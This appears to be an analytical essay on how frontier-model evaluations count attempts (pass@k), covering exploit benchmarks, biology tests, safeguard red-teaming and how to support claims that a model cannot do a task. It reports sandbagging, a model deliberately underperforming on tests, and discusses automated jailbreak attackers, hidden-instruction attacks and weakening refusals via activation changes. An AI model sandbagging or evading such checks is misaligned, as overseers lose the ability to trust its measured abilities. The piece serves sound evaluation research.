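ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the software, and the benchmark divides this task into 16 steps. OpenAI makes five attempts at each flaw and counts a step if any attempt reaches it, so one attempt that gains full control earns all 16. Anthropic also makes five attempts but averages their scores, which gives 11.8 steps out of 16. In a second mode, where software tells the model to keep trying whenever it stops early, Anthropic's average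 rises to 12.6. Across both modes, 222 of 410 attempts gained full control.

The scores of 100% and 74% are therefore weak evidence about which model is better. Suppose a model gains full control in 30% of its attempts on every flaw and reaches no steps in the rest. Its average score is 30%, but its pooled score is 83% over five attempts and 66% over three. Anthropic also reports a score based on three randomly chosen attempts, so at least three scoring methods can be applied to much the same data.

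OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Astra's 100% is inflated because the model had memorized older flaws. On flaws disclosed after its training cutoff, it scored 39.0%, according to noze. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. OpenAI describes the newer score as how often the model gained full control, and does not say whether it pooled attempts or how many.

SRE-Bench asks a model to work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the programs had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% within four, so most of its failures were evidently on programs that it seldom or never solved. But for each of the 82 programs it failed four times, the 95% upper bound on its success probability is 53%, so four attempts are too few to show that the model was unable to solve a particular program.

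On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular reported how many scenarios each model solved at least once and its average success rate. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, solved nine scenarios at least once and Sol solved six, a ratio of 1.5. Their average success rates were 59% and 27%, a ratio of 2.2. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how many of Sol's six scenarios it solved only rarely.

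Some testers limit time or computation instead of attempts. On ExploitGym, which contains 869 known flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours in one condition and six in another. OpenAI capped tokens instead of time and plotted the success rate against the tokens used. Such a curve shows the effect of a longer attempt, which may differ from the effect of a new attempt from scratch.

The test closest to OpenAI's formal threshold did not measure a success rate. One way for a model to reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system kernel, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it produced a working exploit for a version of the browser that lacked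 some protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It took less than 12 hours to produce an exploit for the kernel.

Together with the benchmarks, these successes led OpenAI to conclude that the model had reached the Critical level. One success per target is strong evidence here because a working exploit for a well-protected browser is hardly ever a fluke. The model could use up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of the task, and a 29-hour run is enough time to try many ideas that fail, so the success was not a single sample in the sense of pass@1.

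Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, even though the model produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test. The higher tier requires complete and autonomous operations with "novel offensive capability development", and Anthropic said it had not yet seen novel offensive capability. The Firefox test starts from known crashes and leaves out some of the browser's defenses, so even succeeding on every attempt would not meet that definition.

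### Biology tests

Most of the biology tests have numerical thresholds, although crossing one does not by itself determine the risk level. The bracketed figures in the table are upper bounds, which OpenAI calculates by counting each refusal as a success.

| Test | Tester | Attempts | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | OpenAI | Not stated | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
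| Virology troubleshooting | Anthropic | Not stated | 22.1% | 58% |
| ProtocolQA | OpenAI | Not stated | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge | OpenAI | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | Not stated | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Long virology tasks | Anthropic | Not stated | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| DNA screening evasion | Anthropic | Not stated | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
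| RNA prediction and design | Anthropic | 8 | Mean above the 75th percentile of people, and above the best person | First threshold crossed |
| Virus shell prediction | Anthropic | 8 per condition | Mean above a simple baseline | Crossed |
| Virus shell prediction | OpenAI | Not stated | 0.600 | 0.528 |

OpenAI also reports three new prediction tests without attempt counts, and GPT-6 Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them.

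Some of OpenAI's scores must come from more than one pass through the questions. The virology test has 322 questions with no partial credit, so a single pass would give a whole number of correct answers, but the reported score of 55.78% corresponds to 179.6. The score is presumably an average over several runs, which would make it an estimate of pass@1. A reader cannot calculate pass@k or the uncertainty from it.

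OpenAI and Anthropic both take the virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit research organization, and cite the same experts, who averaged 22.1%. Anthropic considers a model notable if it reaches that average, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Both models exceed both thresholds.

Anthropic and OpenAI both worked with the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics to develop a test in which models predict which variants of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. In Anthropic's main condition, the model gets no labeled examples and must achieve a higher mean score than a simple use of a public protein model. OpenAI provides 5,000 labeled examples and requires a rank correlation of 0.600, about twice the 0.288 that such a baseline scores on its version. These differences may explain why Mythos 5.1 crossed Anthropic's threshold and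 GPT-6 Astra did not cross OpenAI's, so the results do not show that Mythos 5.1 is better at the task.

A model's result on the RNA test can depend on whether the evaluator uses its average or its best attempt. Models receive measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predict the measurements for others and design new sequences. Anthropic compared eight attempts by each model with the scores of 57 people. The second threshold requires a model's mean score to exceed the top human score. Mythos 5.1's mean did not reach that level on prediction, but one of its eight attempts did, so the model would have crossed both prediction thresholds under a best-of-eight rule.

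Anthropic's rule makes sense for a user who will run the model once. A user who runs it eight times benefits from the best attempt only if they can recognize it. That may be possible for predictions, because the user can set aside some measured sequences to check them against. The second threshold compares the model's typical attempt with the human benchmark, which is the best result among 57 people.

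Anthropic also tested models that could learn from earlier attempts. It gave each model eight graded reports from an older Claude model, a larger token budget and 24 hours instead of two. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but pass@k does not capture this kind of improvement.

In the DNA screening test, a model succeeds on a pathogen if it meets all five criteria just once, as Mythos 5.1 did for one pathogen. But even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires success on all ten pathogens, so a model that succeeded on nine of them every time would still fall below it. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing design would work in a laboratory.

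### How refusals change the score

Models trained to be safe refuse some of the questions in these tests, and testers score these refusals differently. On the 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scores 63% if refusals count as failures, which is below the 80% threshold, and 90% if they count as successes, as they do in OpenAI's upper bound. The two scores are consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers.

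SecureBio, which also tested the model, leaves out refused questions. On the tacit knowledge test, this method would give 38 of 44, or 86%. The method is close to Harding and Sharadin's rule of judging only outputs that are attempts at the task. The score can still be too high if the model refuses questions it would have got wrong, or too low if it refuses questions it would have got right. For some tests, both developers avoid this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks most of the training to refuse.

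### AI research

In OpenAI's main test of research ability, a model has to find 41 real bugs that took the company's researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this score is below its threshold for High capability but does not give the threshold or the number of attempts.

Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests of AI research because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. In its newer test, CoBench, a model is given a past state of the company's code and records and must diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, but the company bases its decision mainly on its everyday use of the model for research, during which the model often stated guesses as facts and repeated actions that were not working.

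One of Anthropic's criteria for automated AI research implies a limit on attempts. A model meets the criterion if it could fully replace the company's researchers and engineers at up to five times their cost. If one attempt at a task costs 1% of what a researcher would, 500 attempts fit within this limit, provided checking them is free. If someone has to read each result, the limit allows far fewer. A cost limit can therefore define an ability without fixing k, but it has to include the cost of checking.

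The other criterion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace due to AI, and had not observed one. After the next version was released, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to Anthropic's decision that this threshold still did not apply. The objection cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was already speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on biology, but wrote that the company should state what higher number would have changed it.

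### Larger budgets for testing safeguards

The same companies assume much more persistence when they test a model's safeguards. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The model's pass rate is pass^k with k = n, and subtracting it from 1 gives the attacker's pass@k. OpenAI reports the result as a function of n instead of choosing a single n.

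Anthropic's automated attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times per run, and the company ran it eight times per model. One group of outside testers sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, and another sent more than 6,700 prompts.

These budgets are not directly comparable with five attempts at an exploit, because a request may take seconds while a single ExploitBench attempt can last 300 turns. But small budgets can be just as misleading about safeguards as about capabilities. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in a test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content. If each attempt independently had that chance of failing, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

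### Headline scores on public benchmarks

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. The ExploitBench figure pools five attempts per flaw, while a score on a mathematics benchmark usually means the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. A reader who sees the three percentages together has no reason to suspect that they may allow different numbers of attempts.

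Benchmarks also differ in the attempts they allow. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, accepts two answers per puzzle and counts the puzzle as solved if either is right, which amounts to pass@2 if the answers are independent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games in which a model can learn from its mistakes as it plays, so the number of independent samples doesn't usefully describe the effort. A developer can also raise a model's score on a benchmark that nominally allows one attempt by generating several candidates in parallel and submitting the best, as Singh and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-bench Lite.

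### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has popularized a measure of ability that specifies how reliably a model must succeed. It measures the difficulty of each task by how long skilled people take to do it, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80%. OpenAI uses a 50% horizon in its own tests of competition mathematics that the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

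The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task length t. With h for the 50% horizon and b for how steeply success falls,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/b). If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours. On the same curve, the success rate drops to 0.1% at about 8,000 hours, or four working years. Someone who counted one success in a thousand attempts as an ability would therefore credit the model with tasks 4,000 times as long as someone who required 80%. No data support the curve that far out, but the example shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

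Like pass@1, the horizon is based on an average over tasks and does not measure how much further attempts would help, so it cannot replace pass@k for a user who can check many attempts.

METR also considered reliability when it assessed Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", and Anthropic printed this conclusion in its system card. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

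### What frameworks and rules require

The developers' safety frameworks define dangerous capabilities with words such as "can" and "ability", without specifying a success rate or a number of attempts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company identifies how a model could lead to such harm, then the minimal capabilities the model would need. Because this ties the definition to a path to harm, the required success rate should in principle depend on how many failures an attacker on that path could tolerate.

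Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as holistic. In April 2026, the company added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. Google also uses alert thresholds set below the critical ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical one, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Alert thresholds leave a margin for abilities that testing missed, whether because of too few attempts or for other reasons.

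The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to a rule about effort. Companies that sign it agree to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers realistically could. The code mentions adjusting the computation a model uses at inference, but it does not set a value of k. A signatory that gives a model five attempts at an exploit would have to argue that a realistic attacker would not make many more.

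OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound on what GPT-6 Astra might do, and says that better prompts, further training, longer runs, new kinds of interaction and different supporting software could reveal more. It does not list more attempts, although they require no skill and three extra attempts raised the model's score on SRE-Bench by 11 points.

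## Choosing a sampling budget for a claim of inability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it could not carry out some dangerous action. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an inability argument, which aims to prove that the model would fail even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. This definition doesn't specify the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p = 0.001 per sample, "it cannot do this" is a good prediction for one attempt but a bad one for 10,000.

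A claim that a model cannot do a task is incomplete without the number of attempts, who checks the outputs, how expensive each check is, and what expense or harm a failed attempt causes. The last three largely determine the number of attempts, because people stop when continuing becomes too expensive or too dangerous.

### One success probability in three settings

Suppose a free and reliable program can check each output, for example by running an exploit against a copy of the target software. At p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 samples on average. If each sample uses 1,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, 1,000 samples cost $26 with Claude Haiku 4.5, $104 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $260 with Claude Fable 5.1, at the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Users who can wait for batch processing pay half. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the samples cost $208 at the price listed in *GPT-6.2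 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). A 95% chance of success costs about three times as much. Most people who wanted the result could afford this, so it would be misleading to tell them that the model cannot do the task.

Long attempts cost far more. At $300 each, the limit that Epoch AI set for its open mathematical conjectures, 1,000 attempts cost $300,000.

Now suppose an expert needs half an hour to check each output. The model still needs 1,000 samples on average, but checking them takes about 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. At $100 an hour, checking costs $50,000, about 480 times as much as the samples from Opus 5.5. An expert who stops after one 40-hour week will have checked 80 outputs, with a 7.7% chance of finding one that works.

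A quick filter can reduce the time an expert spends checking outputs. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses among several cheap verifiers for each response and uses a costly ground-truth check to learn which of them to trust. A filter can be useful even if most of what it accepts is wrong. If it accepts every correct output and 1% of the wrong ones, the expert reads about 11 outputs instead of 1,000, which takes five and a half hours instead of 500. Before assuming that users will have to read every output, an evaluator should ask whether those users could write such a filter.

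In other cases, a failed attempt is irreversible or exposes the user. A fraudster who asks a model for a message to one particular bank official may get only one chance to send it, and the relevant figure is then 0.1%. If each failure exposes the user with probability d, the chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

At p = 0.001, the user's chance of succeeding before being exposed is 0.1% if every failure exposes them, 1% if one in ten does, 9% if one in 100 does and 50% if one in 1,000 does. The 0.1% figure also holds only if the user cannot rehearse. That is more likely with the bank official than with software, because an attacker who can install the target software at home can fail a thousand times in private and then use only the exploit that worked.

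### How the budget follows from the costs

A user's sampling budget is roughly what they are willing to spend divided by the cost of one attempt. That cost includes the sample, the check and the expected damage from failing, so the budget should grow as checking gets cheaper. The table shows how many attempts $10,000 buys when Opus 5.5 generates the samples and an expert checks them for $100 an hour.

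| Setting | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Chance of success at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free automatic verifier | $0.10 | about 96,000 | over 99.9% |
| Cheap filter, then the expert | $0.65 | about 15,300 | over 99.9% |
| Expert reads every output | $50.10 | 199 | 18% |
| First failure exposes the user | $0.10 | 1 | 0.1% |

An inability claim is harder to support than to refute. To show with 95% confidence that a user with k attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs about 58 times k straight failures, or 59 if only the first attempt counts. If the user has $10,000 to spend, an evaluator paying the same prices would have to spend about $584,000. This holds whether a program or an expert checks the answers, because a cheaper check gives the user more attempts but lowers the evaluator's cost per attempt by the same factor. Evaluators can save money if they have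 an answer key that users lack.

Pass@k assumes that the user will always recognize a correct sample if there is one. This assumption is cautious for a claim of inability, because it can only overstate what a user would achieve with the same samples. If pass@199 is low, someone who draws 199 samples and judges them badly will do no better, so the evaluator does not need to imitate a user's bad judgment.

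### Many users who are not searching

A rare output can also appear without anyone looking for it. If a behavior has p = 0.000001, it will occur about ten times in ten million uses, and the chance that it never occurs is about one in 22,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that, at the same probability, a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average.

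This matters most when the output does harm without anyone selecting it, as when a model gives dangerous medical advice or an agent deletes someone's files.

The ten million uses must also be ones in which the behavior could arise. If p applies only to conversations that raise the subject, and only one in 1,000 does, the expected number of occurrences is 0.01 rather than ten. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats the probability of a rare behavior as a property of the model together with a distribution of prompts. Its estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output varied substantially with the distribution chosen.

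Angell and colleagues also measured how much a single sample misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, with errors spread evenly across requests, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if none were harmful. It cannot have made errors that way on Olmo's answers, because Olmo's share would have been higher than 17.9%.

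Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered version gives harmful answers to a request 10% of the time, and each has a weight of 0.001. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate of p, the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer, is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers in 500 tries. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

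Importance sampling suits behaviors that a model usually refuses, because researchers know how to weaken refusals. To estimate a one-in-a-million chance of solving a hard problem this way, an evaluator would need a similar model that solves it much more often, and may not have one.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to use a test of a few hundred prompts to predict what a model would do across many thousands. They measured each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sample shows the unwanted behavior. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts where this chance is highest, so they extrapolated from the ten highest values.

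The extrapolation relies on a power law. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. Looking at ten times as many prompts cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent falls to 2.67 and then to 1.78. One prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 1.7%. A developer could thus anticipate the behavior on prompts too rare to appear in the test.

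When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability across many settings were less accurate, with an average error on a logarithmic scale of a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous here because they make a model look safer than it is.

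These forecasts are accurate enough to show that a clean test of 900 prompts can be misleading, but too rough to support a precise inability claim. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, and assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as test prompts and that users do not adapt to the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, add that the power law may reflect differences between prompts more than variation in a model's answers to one prompt. The power law therefore applies more directly to a population of users with different prompts than to one person who sends the same prompt 90,000 times.

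In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. OpenAI checks these forecasts after release. One hypothesis they registered in advance was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. This is a good form for a negative claim because it includes the rate below which the test would miss the behavior. A behavior just below that rate could still occur nearly 300 times in ten million replies.

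Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehavior per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. More samples from the same simulation would have made the estimate more precise without removing the error those differences caused.

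### Objections to a budget based on costs

With an unlimited budget, every model can do everything, and so can UNIFORM, the imaginary program that draws its tokens at random. A budget based on costs avoids this. At ten cents a sample, a billion dollars buys ten billion samples, far too few for UNIFORM to write even a short program.

Such a budget changes when prices change. With the same token counts as before, 1,000 samples cost $390 from Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, and $104 from Opus 5.5. The cost of checking can fall much more suddenly. If someone releases a free program that does the expert's half-hour check, the user with $10,000 goes from 199 attempts to about 96,000, and an inability claim can become false although nobody has changed the model. A claim should therefore have a date, and developers who cannot withdraw a model after release should allow for cheaper checking.

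Small budgets, by contrast, don't account for determined users. Developers who report a number of attempts usually report between four and eight, and five straight failures are compatible with a 45% chance of success per attempt. Harding and Sharadin call a test ecologically valid if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. By that standard, five attempts are a fair test for a user who has to pay an expert $5,000 to check each attempt, but not for one who can run a test program overnight.

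A determined user may also use better prompts, and a good evaluator can learn more from one skilled attempt than from thousands of plain ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no harmful outputs supports a lower rate of harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harm, the result favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favors 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Now suppose an attack works 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on safe ones. One failed attempt favors "safe" by a factor of nine. Reaching the same factor in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05% would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output. Kaur's numbers for the attack are invented, and evaluators rarely know how well an attack separates safe models from dangerous ones.

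The formula for pass@k also doesn't apply when a model learns from its failures. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a problem, with feedback after each failure. On 28 tasks that require reasoning in a specialized domain, independent sampling solved at most four (about 14%). With feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50%. Feedback also changed the gap between the best and worst models, which grew from 10.8 to 51.7 percentage points on one set of programming problems and shrank from 33.3 to 6.7 on a set of complicated instructions. Pass@5 is therefore a poor predictor of how the same model will do in five attempts with feedback.

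How much a model gains depends on who writes the feedback. Some of the feedback Yen and colleagues tested drew on the grading criteria or on failed tests, and a user who could write equally good criticism might already know much of the answer. For a claim of inability, the evaluator should give feedback that a realistic user could give. The simplest approach is to count a whole session, with all its corrections, as one attempt. Sessions that start from scratch are independent, so the formula still applies, with p as the chance that one session succeeds.

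More attempts do not help if a model deliberately does worse in tests than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, 6,000 failures may show only what the model does when it recognizes a test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging when it argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. The paper also objects that some of the company's evaluations were less independent than their number suggested.

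### Reporting p or the whole curve

An expert's hourly rate is not a fact about the model, and p does not depend on it. The rate matters only when someone decides which values of p are low enough to count as inability. This suggests that evaluators should report p, or an upper bound on it, and let readers supply their own budgets. That works well for a single task, because anyone who knows p can calculate the chance of success for any number of independent attempts.

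For a benchmark, one average p is not enough to calculate pass@k, because the problems differ in difficulty. Evaluators could instead publish the number of attempts and successes on each problem. Readers could then draw the pass@k curve, at least for k up to the number of attempts per problem. This takes almost no extra work once the evaluator has run the test.

A curve does not settle whether to release the model, though, because a developer can point to its low end and a critic to its high end. Somebody has to decide which users the claim is about, and the report should give the sampling budget for those users along with the curve. It should also describe the test because, as Kaur notes, the measured rate depends on the prompts, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method as well as on the model.

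### A complete claim

Suppose a company wants to claim that its model cannot exploit a particular flaw in a browser. It expects an attacker to have $500. Each attempt costs $5, including an automatic test on a private copy of the browser, so the attacker can make 100 attempts and loses nothing else when they fail. The company spends $30,000 on 6,000 attempts with a version of the model without refusal training, and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.05%, which limits the attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts to 4.9%.

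The same result would not support a claim about 1,000 such attackers. Between them they would make 100,000 attempts, and at the upper bound about 50 of those would succeed. To show that the whole group had less than a 5% chance of even one success, the company would need about 5.8 million failures, at a cost of $29 million. Its claim should therefore be limited to one attacker, and could read as follows:

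> As of December 2026, one person who makes up to 100 independent attempts to exploit this flaw with this model has less than a 5% chance of success, with 95% confidence. Each attempt costs $5, including an automatic test on a private copy of the browser. The claim is based on 6,000 failed attempts under the same settings by a version of the model without refusal training. It assumes that the model was not sandbagging, and does not cover people who give the model feedback between attempts or groups who make more than 100 attempts in total.
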